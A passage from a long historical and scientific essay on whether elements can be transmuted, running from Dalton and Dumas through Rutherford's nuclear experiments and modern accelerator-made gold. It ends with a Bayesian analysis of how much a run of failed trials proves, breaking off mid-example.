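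In the same year as the ammonium experiment, John Dalton published the theory that did most to make transmutation look hopeless. Dalton thought that each element has its own kind of atom, with a characteristic weight, and that chemical reactions only join or separate these atoms. In a passage from *A New System of Chemical Philosophy* (1808) quoted by Frostburg State University, he wrote that people might as well try to add a planet to the solar system "as to create or destroy a particle of hydrogen". If lead and gold have different atoms, and reactions only rearrange atoms, then no reaction can turn lead into gold. Chemists could now explain why the alchemists had failed, which they could not do from the failures alone.

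The evidence for the theory did not justify a claim as strong as the comparison with planets. Atoms explain well why elements combine in fixed proportions by weight, but they would explain it equally well if each atom were a tight cluster of smaller parts that chemists had not learned to separate. Dalton acknowledged this in the second part of the same book, published in 1810, where he wrote that chemists did not know any of the so-called elements to be absolutely indecomposable, and should call them simple only until somebody broke them down.

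William Prout, an English physician, soon proposed that atoms do have parts. In 1815 he argued that the atomic weights of the elements are whole-number multiples of the weight of hydrogen, and a year later he suggested that all of them might consist of a single original matter, which he called protyle. If carbon is six units of hydrogen packed together and iron twenty-eight, as the weights then in use seemed to imply, changing one into the other is a matter of repacking. Berzelius's more careful measurements of 1818 showed that the rule could not hold for every element. Chlorine was the best-known exception, at about 35.5. (Natural chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes, each with a nearly whole-number weight, so Prout was closer to the truth than Berzelius's figures suggested.)

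Chemists were also discovering that the same ingredients can make very different substances. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler tried to prepare a salt called ammonium cyanate and got urea, a component of urine, which contains the same elements in the same proportions. Chemists called such compounds isomers. They already knew that charcoal and diamond were forms of one element. They had also identified dozens of elements, and many chemists thought it unlikely that nature had so many basic substances. It therefore seemed possible that some of the metals were isomers of one another.

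### Dumas reopens the question

Jean-Baptiste Dumas, a leading French chemist of the century, took this possibility seriously. In lectures published in 1837, he asked whether simple bodies could be isomers and said that a positive answer would give the search for the philosophers' stone some chance of success. Anatrini argues that Dumas was describing a possibility for which he knew he had no proof. Alexandre Baudrimont, another French chemist, went further and thought that metals probably were compounds. But he acknowledged that chemists of his day could not find anything in gold except gold, or make gold from anything else. He called this "the limit of experience" and everything beyond it conjecture.

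In 1851, Dumas gave a more specific argument at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Ipswich. Some elements come in groups of three with similar properties, and the middle one has an atomic weight about halfway between the other two. On the figures he used, chlorine weighed 35 and iodine 125, which average to 80, the weight of bromine. Sulfur at 16 and tellurium at 64 average to 40, the weight of selenium. Compounds often form regular series like this because they share ingredients, so Dumas wondered whether the middle element might be made of the outer two. A chemist might then make the middle element by splitting the particles of both outer elements and joining half of one to half of the other. He added that neither lead and silver nor mercury and gold seemed to be related in this way, so even if he was right, the alchemists had chosen the wrong metals.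 Michael Faraday, who was in the audience, said he hoped Dumas was setting chemists on the right path.

### Tiffereau and the Academy's inquiry

This is why the Academy was willing to hear Cyprien-Théodore Tiffereau, a photographer who had trained as a chemist. He had spent several years in Mexico, where he believed he had made gold three times. In his fullest account, he put filings of silver alloyed with copper into nitric acid, left them in the sun for weeks, and then boiled the mixture dry with fresh acid several times until the remaining particles were golden yellow. Back in France, he could not repeat the result. In 1853 he published a short memoir arguing that metals are compounds, and in October the Academy invited him to present his results.

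The same Academy had decided in 1775 to stop examining perpetual-motion machines, but it appointed a commission of three eminent chemists, Dumas, Louis-Jacques Thenard and Michel-Eugène Chevreul, to examine Tiffereau's gold. They asked for details of the method, which Tiffereau sent in May 1854, after he had applied for a patent. He asked the chemists to help him find out why the process worked only in Mexico, and suggested that French sunlight might be too weak. He sent further memoirs that year and collected them in a booklet in 1855. According to Principe, the commission never reached a verdict because nobody had replicated the experiments.

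An assayer named Alexandre Levol tried to repeat Tiffereau's experiment at the Imperial Mint in 1854. Anatrini calls the results ambiguous, though they were enough to end official interest, and notes that Levol did not follow Tiffereau's original procedure. Two chemists published the only known modern repetition in 1976, but they did not follow it either. As far as anyone knows, only Tiffereau has tried the exact recipe, so the record of failures alone leaves open whether it works. Chemists can still dismiss the recipe because they know that acid and sunlight do not change nuclei.

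Some of the metal survives. Tiffereau deposited a sample at the Academy in a sealed packet, in 1852 according to Anatrini and 1853 according to Principe. Principe opened the packet in 2015 and found grains of yellow metal, the largest about the size of a pinhead, and a note dating the product to Guadalajara in November 1846. As of 2023 no one had analyzed the metal. Nitric acid dissolves silver and copper but leaves gold behind, so Tiffereau may have extracted gold that was already in his silver. But the note gives the original yield as about three grams. If he started with ten grams of filings, as in his fullest account, he would have had to overlook a large amount of gold.

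### From "not yet" to "never"

Dumas went back to measuring atomic weights, and in 1859 he gave perhaps the clearest statement of the chemists' position during an argument with the physicist César Despretz about whether metals are elements. Dumas said that the "infinite manipulations" of a century of laboratories and industry had left no doubt that chemists could not decompose metals, and he saw no need to repeat the demonstrations. But he also thought there was reason to doubt that metals were simple substances. He said that heat and ordinary electricity would not break them down, and that doing so would take "forces that we are unaware of, or reactions that no one has imagined". He expected the problem to occupy people for centuries.

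Dumas claimed only that transmutation was impossible by particular means. His theory about groups of elements was wrong, and the Italian chemist Stanislao Cannizzaro criticized him for comparing the wrong quantities. But Dumas was right about the limits of the evidence, and fairly close on what it would take to get beyond them.

After that, chemists became more confident that metals could not be transmuted. In 1860 most chemists at an international congress in Karlsruhe endorsed Cannizzaro's system of atomic weights, which made it easier to think of atoms as real objects. Anatrini thinks this probably helped to end speculation like Dumas's. Principe writes that by the end of the century the Academy had no interest in Tiffereau because it considered the question settled. Tiffereau kept trying to explain why his process failed in France, and after biologists discovered nitrifying microbes in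 1890, he proposed that Mexico had microbes that helped to transmute metals.

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had given the strongest version of this conclusion in 1873, in a lecture on molecules to the British Association in Bradford. He used "molecule" to mean the smallest portion of a substance, including an element such as hydrogen. Astronomers had found that hydrogen in distant stars gives the same pattern of colors in a spectroscope as hydrogen on Earth, so its molecules must vibrate at exactly the same rates everywhere. Maxwell inferred that no natural process had ever changed them at all. He said that molecules remain "unbroken and unworn" even if the solar systems built from them fall apart.

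Maxwell's claim goes far beyond anything Lavoisier or Dumas had said, because it concerns what can happen in nature, not just what chemists could do. His evidence was good, and it does count against gradual wear, since worn molecules would differ from fresh ones. But it hardly bears on whether an atom could change suddenly and completely into an atom of another element, because the new atom would match others of its element as exactly as the old one had matched others of its own. Radioactive atoms, which physicists discovered a generation later, change in this way.

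### What the verdict rested on

Reputation explains why French chemists stopped defending gold-making in public in the 1720s, but a bad reputation is not evidence that metals can't be transmuted. Still, the reputation was partly a result of the failures. Distillations points out that alchemy came to look like charlatanry because success was so elusive, and that respectable chemists abandoned gold-making long before they had any theoretical reason to doubt it. If anyone had been able to make gold reliably, Fontenelle could hardly have convinced the public that gold-makers were frauds. Failure probably did more to make the subject embarrassing than to persuade the people who worked on it that transmutation was impossible, and Rouelle's generation shows how much those two effects could differ.

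The claim that chemists could not decompose metals rested on failure, but by 1859 the evidence was much better than alchemists' unsuccessful attempts to make the philosophers' stone. Smelters, assayers and manufacturers had put metals through an enormous range of processes, using balances and reliable tests. Most of them were not looking for transmutation, so not finding it gave them no reason to stop. But if ordinary chemical treatment turned lead into silver, somebody would have noticed the unexpected silver. As with Boerhaave's distillations, this evidence covers only the methods that people had used.

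Dalton's atomic theory gave chemists a reason to expect that new reactions would fail to transmute metals as earlier ones had, so they no longer needed to try every recipe. This conclusion about chemical reactions has held up. Maxwell extended it to every natural process because atoms of the same kind are uniform, but they would also be uniform if atoms could change from one kind to another. Physicists had to give up this broader claim.

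## How was transmutation achieved, and what did it overturn?

Physicists discovered transmutation before they could carry it out. In 1896 Henri Becquerel found that uranium salts give off penetrating radiation even in the dark, and two years later other researchers found that thorium does too. Neither metal seemed to be using anything up, so nobody knew where the energy came from. The physicist Ernest Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy explained it through work at McGill University in Montreal between 1901 and 1903, when they found that thorium was producing other elements.

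### Thorium X

In *The Cause and Nature of Radioactivity, Part I*, Rutherford and Soddy (1902) describe dissolving thorium nitrate in water and adding ammonia, which makes the thorium settle out as a solid. The thorium had lost more than half its radioactivity. The missing activity was in the liquid, although the liquid contained practically no thorium. Boiling the liquid away left a small residue that was hundreds of times, and sometimes more than a thousand times, more active than the same weight of thorium. They called the active substance thorium X.

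They left their samples alone over the Christmas vacation. About three weeks later the thorium had recovered nearly all of its activity, and the thorium X had lost nearly all of its activity. They then measured both changes day by day. Thorium X lost half of its activity in about four days, and thorium took about the same time to regain half of what it had lost. If I₀ is the full activity, the thorium X has I₀e^(−λt) left after t days, and the thorium has regained I₀(1 − e^(−λt)), with the same constant λ in both formulas. These formulas follow if thorium makes thorium X at a steady rate and each atom of thorium X has the same fixed chance of decaying each day.

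Rutherford and Soddy could also test the formulas. A half-life of four days means that λ is about 0.17 per day, so thorium with all of its thorium X removed should regain about 16 percent of the normal amount in the next 24 hours. They measured about one sixth.

Rutherford and Soddy considered whether thorium X was just an impurity, but thorium that a Berlin manufacturer had purified by many processes was at least as active as the commercial kind. They also considered whether thorium made other matter in the solution temporarily radioactive. If it did, any reagent that removed the thorium should have left an active liquid behind, but only ammonia did. With sodium carbonate, for example, all the activity stayed with the thorium. They also removed thorium X 23 times in nine days, and as far as they could judge, the thorium was making it as fast at the end as at the start. Boerhaave had wanted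 to show the same thing about his red powder, but his yield fell.

Then they tried to change the rate. They heated thorium over a Bunsen burner for 20 hours, sealed some in a vacuum, and let thorium X decay both in solution and as a dry solid. None of this made a difference. The rate of every chemical reaction they knew of depended on the conditions, so they concluded that this change took place inside the atom and called it "subatomic chemical change".

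Rutherford and Soddy were right that one element was turning into another, but they had some of the details wrong. Thorium X is an isotope of radium, with 88 protons to thorium's 90, and it comes from a rare isotope of thorium that ordinary thorium produces through several steps. Ammonia can't separate the two isotopes of thorium, which is partly why about a quarter of the activity always stayed with the thorium. Soddy later recalled that Rutherford begged him not to call the change transmutation, because people would take them for alchemists.

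### A century of unnoticed decay

Martin Klaproth discovered uranium in 1789, the year Lavoisier published his provisional definition of an element. From then on, chemists kept uranium compounds on their shelves, and uranium atoms in every bottle were turning into other elements. But it takes about 4.5 billion years for half of any quantity of uranium to decay. A kilogram stored from 1789 to 1896 would have lost about 17 millionths of a gram of uranium, too little for any chemist to notice by weighing or analysis.

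Rutherford and Soddy could detect such changes because radiation makes air conduct electricity, and their electrometer responded to very small currents. They estimated that it could register the effect of about a million-millionth of the smallest quantity of matter a balance could detect. They wrote that a change the electrometer picked up within hours might take geological epochs to produce enough matter to weigh.

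In 1857 the French photographic inventor Abel Niépce de Saint-Victor came close to discovering radioactivity when he noticed that uranium salts darken light-sensitive paper in the dark. He attributed the effect to light stored in the salts, and it attracted little attention for forty years. Photography could already show the effect, so the lack of a detector was not the whole problem. Niépce had no reason to suspect that elements change, so he had no reason to interpret the darkening as a sign that they do.

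This weakens the evidence that Dumas relied on in 1859. Assayers would have noticed lead turning into silver in bulk, but their methods could not detect a change affecting one atom in a hundred million, so their experience was not evidence against such small changes.

The alchemists were right that some metals change underground given enough time. But uranium and thorium decay into lead, which the alchemists wanted to turn into gold.

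### Nitrogen into oxygen

Nobody could speed up radioactive decay or choose what it produced. Rutherford got around this in Manchester by firing alpha particles, which are helium nuclei, from a radioactive source at other atoms. The particles travelled at about 6 percent of the speed of light.

In *Collisions of α Particles with Light Atoms*, Rutherford (1919) put a source of alpha particles in a metal box with a small opening, covered the opening with thin silver, and placed a zinc sulfide screen just outside. The screen gives a tiny flash of light when a fast particle hits it, and he and his assistant William Kay counted the flashes by eye. He added enough metal foil to stop the alpha particles and any nitrogen or oxygen atoms they knocked forward. Some flashes remained even when he pumped the air out of the box. When he let in oxygen or carbon dioxide, there were fewer flashes, as he expected,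 because gas absorbs particles. But when he let in dry air, there were more, up to about twice as many as with the box empty.

Rutherford tested whether the particles he was seeing came from hydrogen contamination, the obvious explanation. An alpha particle that hits a hydrogen atom knocks its nucleus forward, and these nuclei travel about as far as the particles he saw, so a little water vapor or dust in the air could have produced the whole effect. Drying the air thoroughly made only a slight difference, and oxygen saturated with water gave far fewer flashes than dry air. He also filtered out the dust through long plugs of cotton wool and took air from outside the building. Finally, he made pure nitrogen chemically. It gave 1.25 times as many flashes as air, as expected if nitrogen causes them, since air is about four fifths nitrogen.

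He wrote that it was difficult to avoid the conclusion that the alpha particles were breaking up nitrogen atoms and releasing hydrogen nuclei, now called protons. He was less sure what the released particles were, because his strongest magnet reduced the number of flashes by only 30 percent, too little to tell ordinary hydrogen from a particle twice as heavy.

Counting flashes also could not show what happened to the alpha particle or the rest of the nitrogen nucleus. By then Rutherford had moved to Cambridge, where he gave this problem first to the Japanese physicist Shimizu and then, in 1921, to a new graduate, Patrick Blackett. They used a cloud chamber, in which water droplets condense along a charged particle's path and make its path visible.

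In his Nobel lecture, *Cloud chamber researches in nuclear physics and cosmic radiation*, Blackett (1948) explains how he automated a cloud chamber to take a photograph every 15 seconds. He began with ordinary collisions, in which an alpha particle bounces off a nucleus and the track forks. From the angles of the fork he calculated the mass of the nucleus, getting 16.72 for oxygen (the correct value is 16.00) and 1.024 for hydrogen (1.008). Having checked the method this way, he took 23,000 photographs in a few months of 1924. They contained over 400,000 tracks, which had to be inspected one by one, and eight of the forks were abnormal.

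If the alpha particle had knocked out a proton and flown on, three tracks should have led away from the collision, made by the alpha particle, the proton and the remaining nucleus. Blackett found only two each time. The nitrogen nucleus had absorbed the alpha particle before it gave off a proton, so what was left was heavier than nitrogen:

¹⁴N + ⁴He → ¹⁷O + ¹H

The product was oxygen-17, an isotope nobody had yet seen in nature. Other researchers soon found it there by studying the light that oxygen compounds absorb and emit. Rutherford had been right that nitrogen was changing, but Blackett remarks that the "disintegration" he described was really a process of integration.

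Only about one alpha particle in 50,000 caused the change. Blackett and D. S. Lees later used a larger chamber to photograph 750,000 tracks in argon and found no disintegrations, although experimenters who counted flashes had already reported that argon disintegrates.

### How much energy it takes

Physicists measure the energy of single particles in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it crosses a potential difference of one volt. At 1,000 °C, hotter than a red-hot retort, the typical thermal energy of a particle is about 0.11 eV. Chemical bonds have energies of a few electronvolts, and enough particles in a furnace reach that energy for chemical reactions to happen quickly.

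Reaching a nucleus is much harder because nuclei have a positive charge and repel one another. For two nuclei with Z₁ and Z₂ protons, the energy needed to bring them within a distance r is about

1.44 × Z₁Z₂ / r million eV,

with r in femtometers (millionths of a billionth of a meter). A proton has a charge of 1 and a mercury nucleus a charge of 80, and they touch when their centers are about 8.2 femtometers apart. This gives a barrier of about 14 million eV, well over a hundred million times the thermal energy in the furnace.

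Some particles in a furnace move much faster than average, but their number falls exponentially as energy increases. The fraction with 14 million eV is a decimal that starts with more than fifty million zeros. Even if a proton got in, it would turn mercury into thallium, which has 81 protons, not into gold. To become gold, the nucleus would have to lose more charge than it gained.

The same formula explains why Rutherford succeeded with nitrogen. The barrier between an alpha particle and a nitrogen nucleus is about 4 million eV, and his fastest alpha particles had 7.7 million. For gold, with 79 protons, the barrier is about 25 million. Rutherford calculated in 1920 that an alpha particle aimed straight at a gold nucleus turns back at 3 × 10⁻¹² centimeters (30 femtometers), more than three times the distance at which the two would touch. Natural alpha particles could transmute light elements,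 but they were too slow to reach the nuclei of the metals alchemists cared about.

### Going through the barrier

Radioactive decay seems to break this rule. An alpha particle leaving a uranium nucleus ought to need nearly 30 million eV to get over the barrier, yet it comes out with only about 4 million. In 1928 George Gamow, and independently Ronald Gurney and Edward Condon, explained this with an effect of the new quantum mechanics that physicists call tunneling. A particle behaves partly like a wave, and the wave extends through the barrier, so there is a small chance of finding the particle on the other side even though it lacks the energy to go over.

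Tunneling explains why a nucleus can decay without added energy. A uranium nucleus has more energy than its decay products, and the alpha particle has repeated chances to tunnel out. Each chance is so small that half the nuclei are still intact after 4.5 billion years. The barrier depends on forces in and near the nucleus, and an extra tenth of an electronvolt of heat leaves it practically unchanged, which is why the Bunsen burner had no effect on the decay of Rutherford and Soddy's thorium.

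Particles can also tunnel into a nucleus. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's Cambridge laboratory, had this in mind when they planned to accelerate protons, according to the *Award ceremony speech* for their 1951 Nobel Prize. Walton recalled in The Scientist that until then they had all believed they would need millions of volts. Gamow's theory suggested that a much lower voltage might be enough for a light element such as lithium, so they set out to build a 300,000-volt machine.

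They then moved to a new laboratory and rebuilt the machine for up to 800,000 volts. CERN Courier attributes the rebuilding mainly to their lack of confidence in the tunneling calculations. On 14 April 1932 they aimed protons at lithium, and a zinc sulfide screen showed flashes from alpha particles. A lithium nucleus has three protons. With a fourth, it splits into two helium nuclei:

⁷Li + ¹H → ⁴He + ⁴He

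Each reaction releases about 17 million eV, far more energy than the proton brings in, but most protons hit no nucleus. In 1933 Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power this way.

Cockcroft and Walton's original machine would probably have been powerful enough. *Experiments on the transmutation of elements by protons* (Oliphant and Rutherford, 1933) notes that their effects were easy to measure at only about 100,000 volts. The theory was better than Cockcroft and Walton had assumed, and part of the delay came from building for voltages they did not need.

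Tunneling helps much less with heavy elements. By a rough calculation, a 100,000-volt proton heading straight for a lithium nucleus has about a one in 500 chance of entering it. For mercury, the chance is about one in 10⁹⁷ because the barrier is higher and thicker. Particles in a furnace have a million times less energy, so their chance is even smaller. Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so more alchemists or more time would not have made up for these odds.

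### Neutrons

In the same year, James Chadwick, another of Rutherford's colleagues, found a way to avoid the barrier. In *The Existence of a Neutron* he identified a particle with nearly the same mass as a proton and no electric charge. Nuclei do not repel neutrons, so even a very slow neutron can enter one.

About 0.15 percent of ordinary mercury is the isotope mercury-196. If a mercury-196 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it becomes mercury-197, which decays into stable gold. The neutron can have as little energy as a gas molecule at room temperature, about 0.025 eV, which is less than the particles in an alchemist's furnace had. A shortage of energy therefore explains only why the alchemists could not force charged particles into a nucleus. They also lacked free neutrons, which no chemical reaction releases and which last about 15 minutes on average before they decay.

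Alchemists did have a few neutrons, because cosmic rays hitting the atmosphere produce them everywhere on Earth. By a rough estimate, these neutrons made some thousands of gold atoms in the bottle of mercury that Boerhaave left shaking in a mill for eight months. That is about a billionth of a billionth of a gram, far too little for his assayer to find. Boerhaave was right that his process did not make gold, but the bottle probably held slightly more gold at the end than at the start.

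### The false gold of the 1920s

In 1924, before anyone had used neutrons to transmute elements, two respected scientists announced that they had made gold from mercury with electricity. Adolf Miethe, a photochemist in Berlin who worked with mercury-vapor lamps, noticed deposits in lamps that had run for a long time. In July he and his assistant Hans Stammreich reported finding gold in the deposits, in amounts well below a milligram. Hantaro Nagaoka, a leading physicist in Tokyo, reported gold after passing powerful electric discharges through mercury.

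Nuclear physics made both false reports more believable than they would have been in 1890, when most chemists would have dismissed them unread. Rutherford had since shown that elements can change, and a mercury nucleus that somehow lost a proton or absorbed an electron would become gold.

Physicists at New York University repeated the work with mercury they had carefully freed of gold, and found no gold afterwards. The German chemist Fritz Haber produced the most thorough refutation. He had spent years trying to extract gold from seawater to help pay Germany's war reparations. The plan failed because seawater held far less gold than earlier analyses had suggested, but it left him with extremely sensitive methods for detecting gold. He collected traces of gold in lead, drove off the lead, much as Boerhaave's assayer had done, and measured the remaining bead under a microscope. In 1926 Haber,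 Johannes Jaenicke and Friedrich Matthias reported that they could find no gold made from mercury, and attributed the earlier results to gold already in the materials.

Mercury dissolves gold easily, and a single distillation can leave traces of gold in the mercury. Running a lamp for a long time could then concentrate those traces where a chemist would find them. Alchemists had probably also mistaken gold already in their ingredients for gold they had made. Sensitive chemical analysis did not protect Miethe from this mistake, because a more sensitive test more easily picks up gold from an electrode or a reagent.

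Later knowledge of nuclei makes the reports even less plausible. If mercury-198 absorbs an electron, it becomes gold-198, which is radioactive and decays back into mercury within days. Only mercury-197 could give stable gold this way, and natural mercury contains none. Removing a proton from mercury-198 would give stable gold, but this takes about 7 million eV, and Miethe's lamps ran at a few hundred volts at most. In 1924 nobody knew enough about isotopes to make this argument in full, so Haber and others had to trace the contamination instead.

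Rutherford's 1919 claim could also have been an error caused by contamination, in his case from stray hydrogen. He ruled out the likely sources before he published, and Blackett later confirmed the change by a different method, in which contamination would have produced visibly different tracks. Nobody found such independent confirmation for the gold.

### Real gold

In 1941, the Harvard physicists Rubby Sherr, Kenneth Bainbridge and H. H. Anderson made gold from mercury using neutrons from a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles in a spiral. A fast neutron can enter a mercury nucleus and drive out a proton, leaving a gold nucleus of the same mass number. Because the gold was radioactive, they could detect it in amounts far too small to weigh and distinguish it from gold in a contaminated reagent. The radioactive gold did not last, however, as it decayed into other elements. Gold-198,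 for instance, turns back into mercury with a half-life of 2.7 days.

Forty years later Kjell Aleklett, Glenn Seaborg and colleagues described making gold from bismuth, which has 83 protons and is next to lead in the periodic table. At the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, they fired carbon and neon nuclei into thin bismuth foils at nearly the speed of light. Some collisions stripped four protons and between 6 and 15 neutrons from a bismuth nucleus, leaving isotopes from gold-190 to gold-199. They identified the gold by its radioactivity. The mixture presumably included stable gold-197, but too little for them to confirm. Seaborg told the Associated Press that gold made this way would cost more than a quadrillion dollars an ounce.

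Near misses between lead nuclei at CERN turned lead into gold, the change alchemists had most wanted, and physicists measured it with a detector called ALICE. As two nuclei pass each other, the electric field of one acts on the other like a burst of high-energy light. The second nucleus can absorb this energy and eject neutrons and protons, and if it loses three protons, it becomes gold.

The experimenters inferred that gold had formed, because nobody can identify the leftover nuclei directly at this collider (ALICE Collaboration, 2024, *Proton emission in ultraperipheral Pb–Pb collisions at √sNN=5.02 TeV*). Detectors 112.5 meters on either side of the collision point measured the emitted protons and neutrons in about two million events recorded in 2018. The physicists then relied on a computer model of the process to get from three missing protons to a gold nucleus. The model's predictions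 agreed with the measured rate for three protons but underestimated the rates for one and two protons by 17 to 25 percent. The conclusion does not depend on this indirect evidence alone, since Gibney (2025) reports that physicists at an older CERN accelerator had already observed lead turning into gold between 2002 and 2004.

The Wigner Research Centre, a physics institute in Budapest, reports that the collider produced about 86 billion gold nuclei, or 29 picograms, during its run from 2015 to 2018. Each nucleus hit the beam pipe or another part of the machine within a fraction of a second and broke apart.

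### A proposal to make gold by the tonne

*Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons* (Rutkowski, Harter and Parisi, 2025) describes the only current plan for making gold in quantity. All three researchers work for Marathon Fusion, a San Francisco company that would profit from the plan. It relies on a fusion reactor in which deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, combine into helium and release neutrons with 14.1 million electronvolts of energy each. These neutrons would turn mercury-198 in a layer around the reactor into gold.

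A fusion plant needs its neutrons to make new tritium from lithium. The proposed reaction absorbs one neutron and releases two, so one can still make tritium. From computer simulations, the company's physicists estimate that a plant could make about two tonnes of gold a year for each gigawatt of heat, and double its revenue.

The physics is plausible. *Self-subsidizing Mercury Remediation with Fusion Reactors* (2026) puts the output of such a plant at about 3.6 × 10²⁰ neutrons a second per gigawatt. To make two tonnes of gold a year, somewhat more than half of these neutrons would have to lead to a gold atom. That is a demanding target, and the plant would also have to make enough tritium. Only about a tenth of natural mercury is mercury-198, so the plant would need enriched mercury or would have to knock several neutrons in turn out of the heavier isotopes, an option the paper considers.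 The paper also presents the process as a way to get rid of toxic mercury and claims that gold could triple a plant's revenue at present prices.

Nobody has built a commercial fusion plant, so this kind of mercury layer hasn't been tested in one. The revenue figures also depend on gold keeping its price, which might fall if many plants sold gold.

### What fell and what stands

The discovery of radioactivity disproved the doctrine that elements never change, along with Maxwell's claim that no natural process alters an atom. Rutherford's nitrogen experiment then showed that people can cause such a change. Chemists also had to change their definition of an element. Lavoisier had defined an element as a substance that chemists had failed to break down, so by his definition uranium might no longer have counted as one after physicists observed it decay. The modern definition is based on the number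 of protons, so uranium is still an element even though it decays.

The narrower claim, that no chemical process turns one metal into another, has survived. It has much better support than it did in 1859, because the energy calculation explains why all the furnaces failed and applies equally to furnaces that nobody has built. If "chemical" just means affecting electrons and leaving nuclei alone, the claim is true by definition, but it was still a substantive discovery that heat, acids, sunlight and batteries are all chemical in that sense, which Dumas could only guess.

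The separation between chemistry and nuclear change has one small exception. Some nuclei decay by absorbing one of their own atom's electrons, so the arrangement of the electrons affects the rate. Beryllium-7, which turns into lithium with a half-life of 53 days, decays up to about one percent faster or slower depending on its chemical surroundings. Chemistry can therefore slightly alter the speed of a transmutation already under way, contrary to what Rutherford and Soddy thought, but it can't start one in a stable metal such as lead.

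The most serious modern challenge came in 1989, when the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons claimed to have produced nuclear fusion in a jar by passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. Many laboratories tried to repeat the experiment within weeks, and most found nothing. Physicists pointed out that ordinary fusion at the claimed rate would have released enough neutrons to kill the people in the room.

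## How much does a run of failures prove?

Physicists who doubted cold fusion could cite a theory of nuclear reactions as well as failed attempts to repeat the experiments, but for most of alchemy's history its critics had no such theory and relied mainly on the failures. Probability theory provides a way to calculate how much failures prove on their own.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how a person should revise a belief in the light of new evidence. It takes its name from Thomas Bayes, an English minister whose essay on the subject appeared in 1764, after his death. The person starts with a prior probability P(H), which is how likely they think a hypothesis H is before seeing the evidence E. They multiply it by the likelihood P(E | H), the probability of seeing E if H is true, and divide by P(E), the probability of seeing E at all:

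P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The result is the posterior probability, or how likely they should think H is after seeing E. To get P(E), they multiply each competing hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and add up the products.

Suppose someone thinks a recipe either never works or works half the time, and considers the two equally likely. A failure is certain if the recipe never works, and has a probability of one half if it works half the time. One failure therefore makes the odds 2 to 1 that the recipe never works, and five failures make them 32 to 1. If two hypotheses make the evidence equally likely, the odds between them do not change.

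### The rule of three

If each trial succeeds with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the success rate at which such a run would be surprising, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 independent failures, this limit is 3/300, or 1 percent. If the true rate were higher than that, 300 failures in a row would happen less than 5 percent of the time. Statisticians therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below 1 percent.

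Doctors use the rule of three for complications they have not yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that no patient had died in their series of operations. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss an example in which radiologists try a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up on a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one has had one. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could still be as high as 1.8 percent, twelve times the old risk. Even if the two agents were equally dangerous, there would be about a 78 percent chance that none of 167 patients would react, so the absence of reactions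 gives little reason to think the new agent is safer.

People can go wrong by treating the limit as an estimate of the actual rate. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate below 3/13,000. If a doctor uses this limit as the true rate, the girl's chance of having the disorder comes out at about 2 percent. With the rate that Winkler and colleagues thought most reasonable, it is about 5 percent, so the apparently cautious figure understates her risk.

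### Laplace's rule, and why it never reaches zero

Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the probability that the next trial will succeed. He assumed that before any trials, every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After n failures, Bayes' rule gives each rate p a weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of success on the next trial is the average of p under these weights:

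∫₀¹ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

The upper integral equals 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) and the lower one equals 1/(n + 1), so the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(n + 2). This result is Laplace's rule of succession for a run of n failures, and after 300 failures it gives a probability of 1/302, or about 0.33 percent.

Laplace applied the same reasoning to the sunrise. He assumed that the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that it would rise tomorrow. Zabell (1989) points out in *The Rule of Succession* that people who mock this calculation usually leave out Laplace's next sentence. There Laplace added that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what causes day and night, so he meant the rule for a person who knows only the count.

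No number of failures can lead from Laplace's assumption to the conclusion that success is impossible. Under a uniform prior, the probability that the success rate is below 1 percent is 1 percent, and the probability that it is below one in a million is one in a million. The single value p = 0 has a prior probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, and zero times anything is still zero. After n failures, the probability that the rate is below some small value x is

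1 − (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹

After 300 failures, the probability that the success rate is below 1 percent is 95 percent, but the probability that it is below one in a thousand is only 26 percent, and that it is below one in a million, 0.03 percent. The probability approaches zero as the threshold does.

This leads to strange predictions. After n failures, the probability that the next m trials all fail is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so after 300 failures the chance of at least one success in the next 301 attempts is even. The nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan worked out a similar case and called the result "at variance with all our notions". He explained that people usually know more than the count, for instance that nature tends to follow uniform laws. In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad showed that the difficulty remains when the number of trials is finite. If there will be a million attempts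 and the first 300 fail, the probability that all million fail is 301/1,000,001.

*J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) recounts that Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys responded to Broad by giving the general law its own prior probability. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane turned this into a specific calculation in 1932. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) explains it by giving the law a prior probability of one half and spreading the other half evenly over all other success rates. If the law is that every trial fails, 300 failures are certain. If the success rate p could be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of 300 failures is the average of (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 1/301. The failures are 301 times as likely under the law, so the law's probability rises from 1/2 to 301/302, or 99.7 percent.

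Under Haldane's method, repeated failures can be strong evidence of impossibility, but only for trials of the same kind. The method allows for two possibilities, that such trials never succeed or that they succeed at some rate. Whether gold can be made at all also depends on methods that nobody has tried.

### An example with three hypotheses

Suppose that a person in the alchemists' time considers three possibilities, with these prior probabilities:

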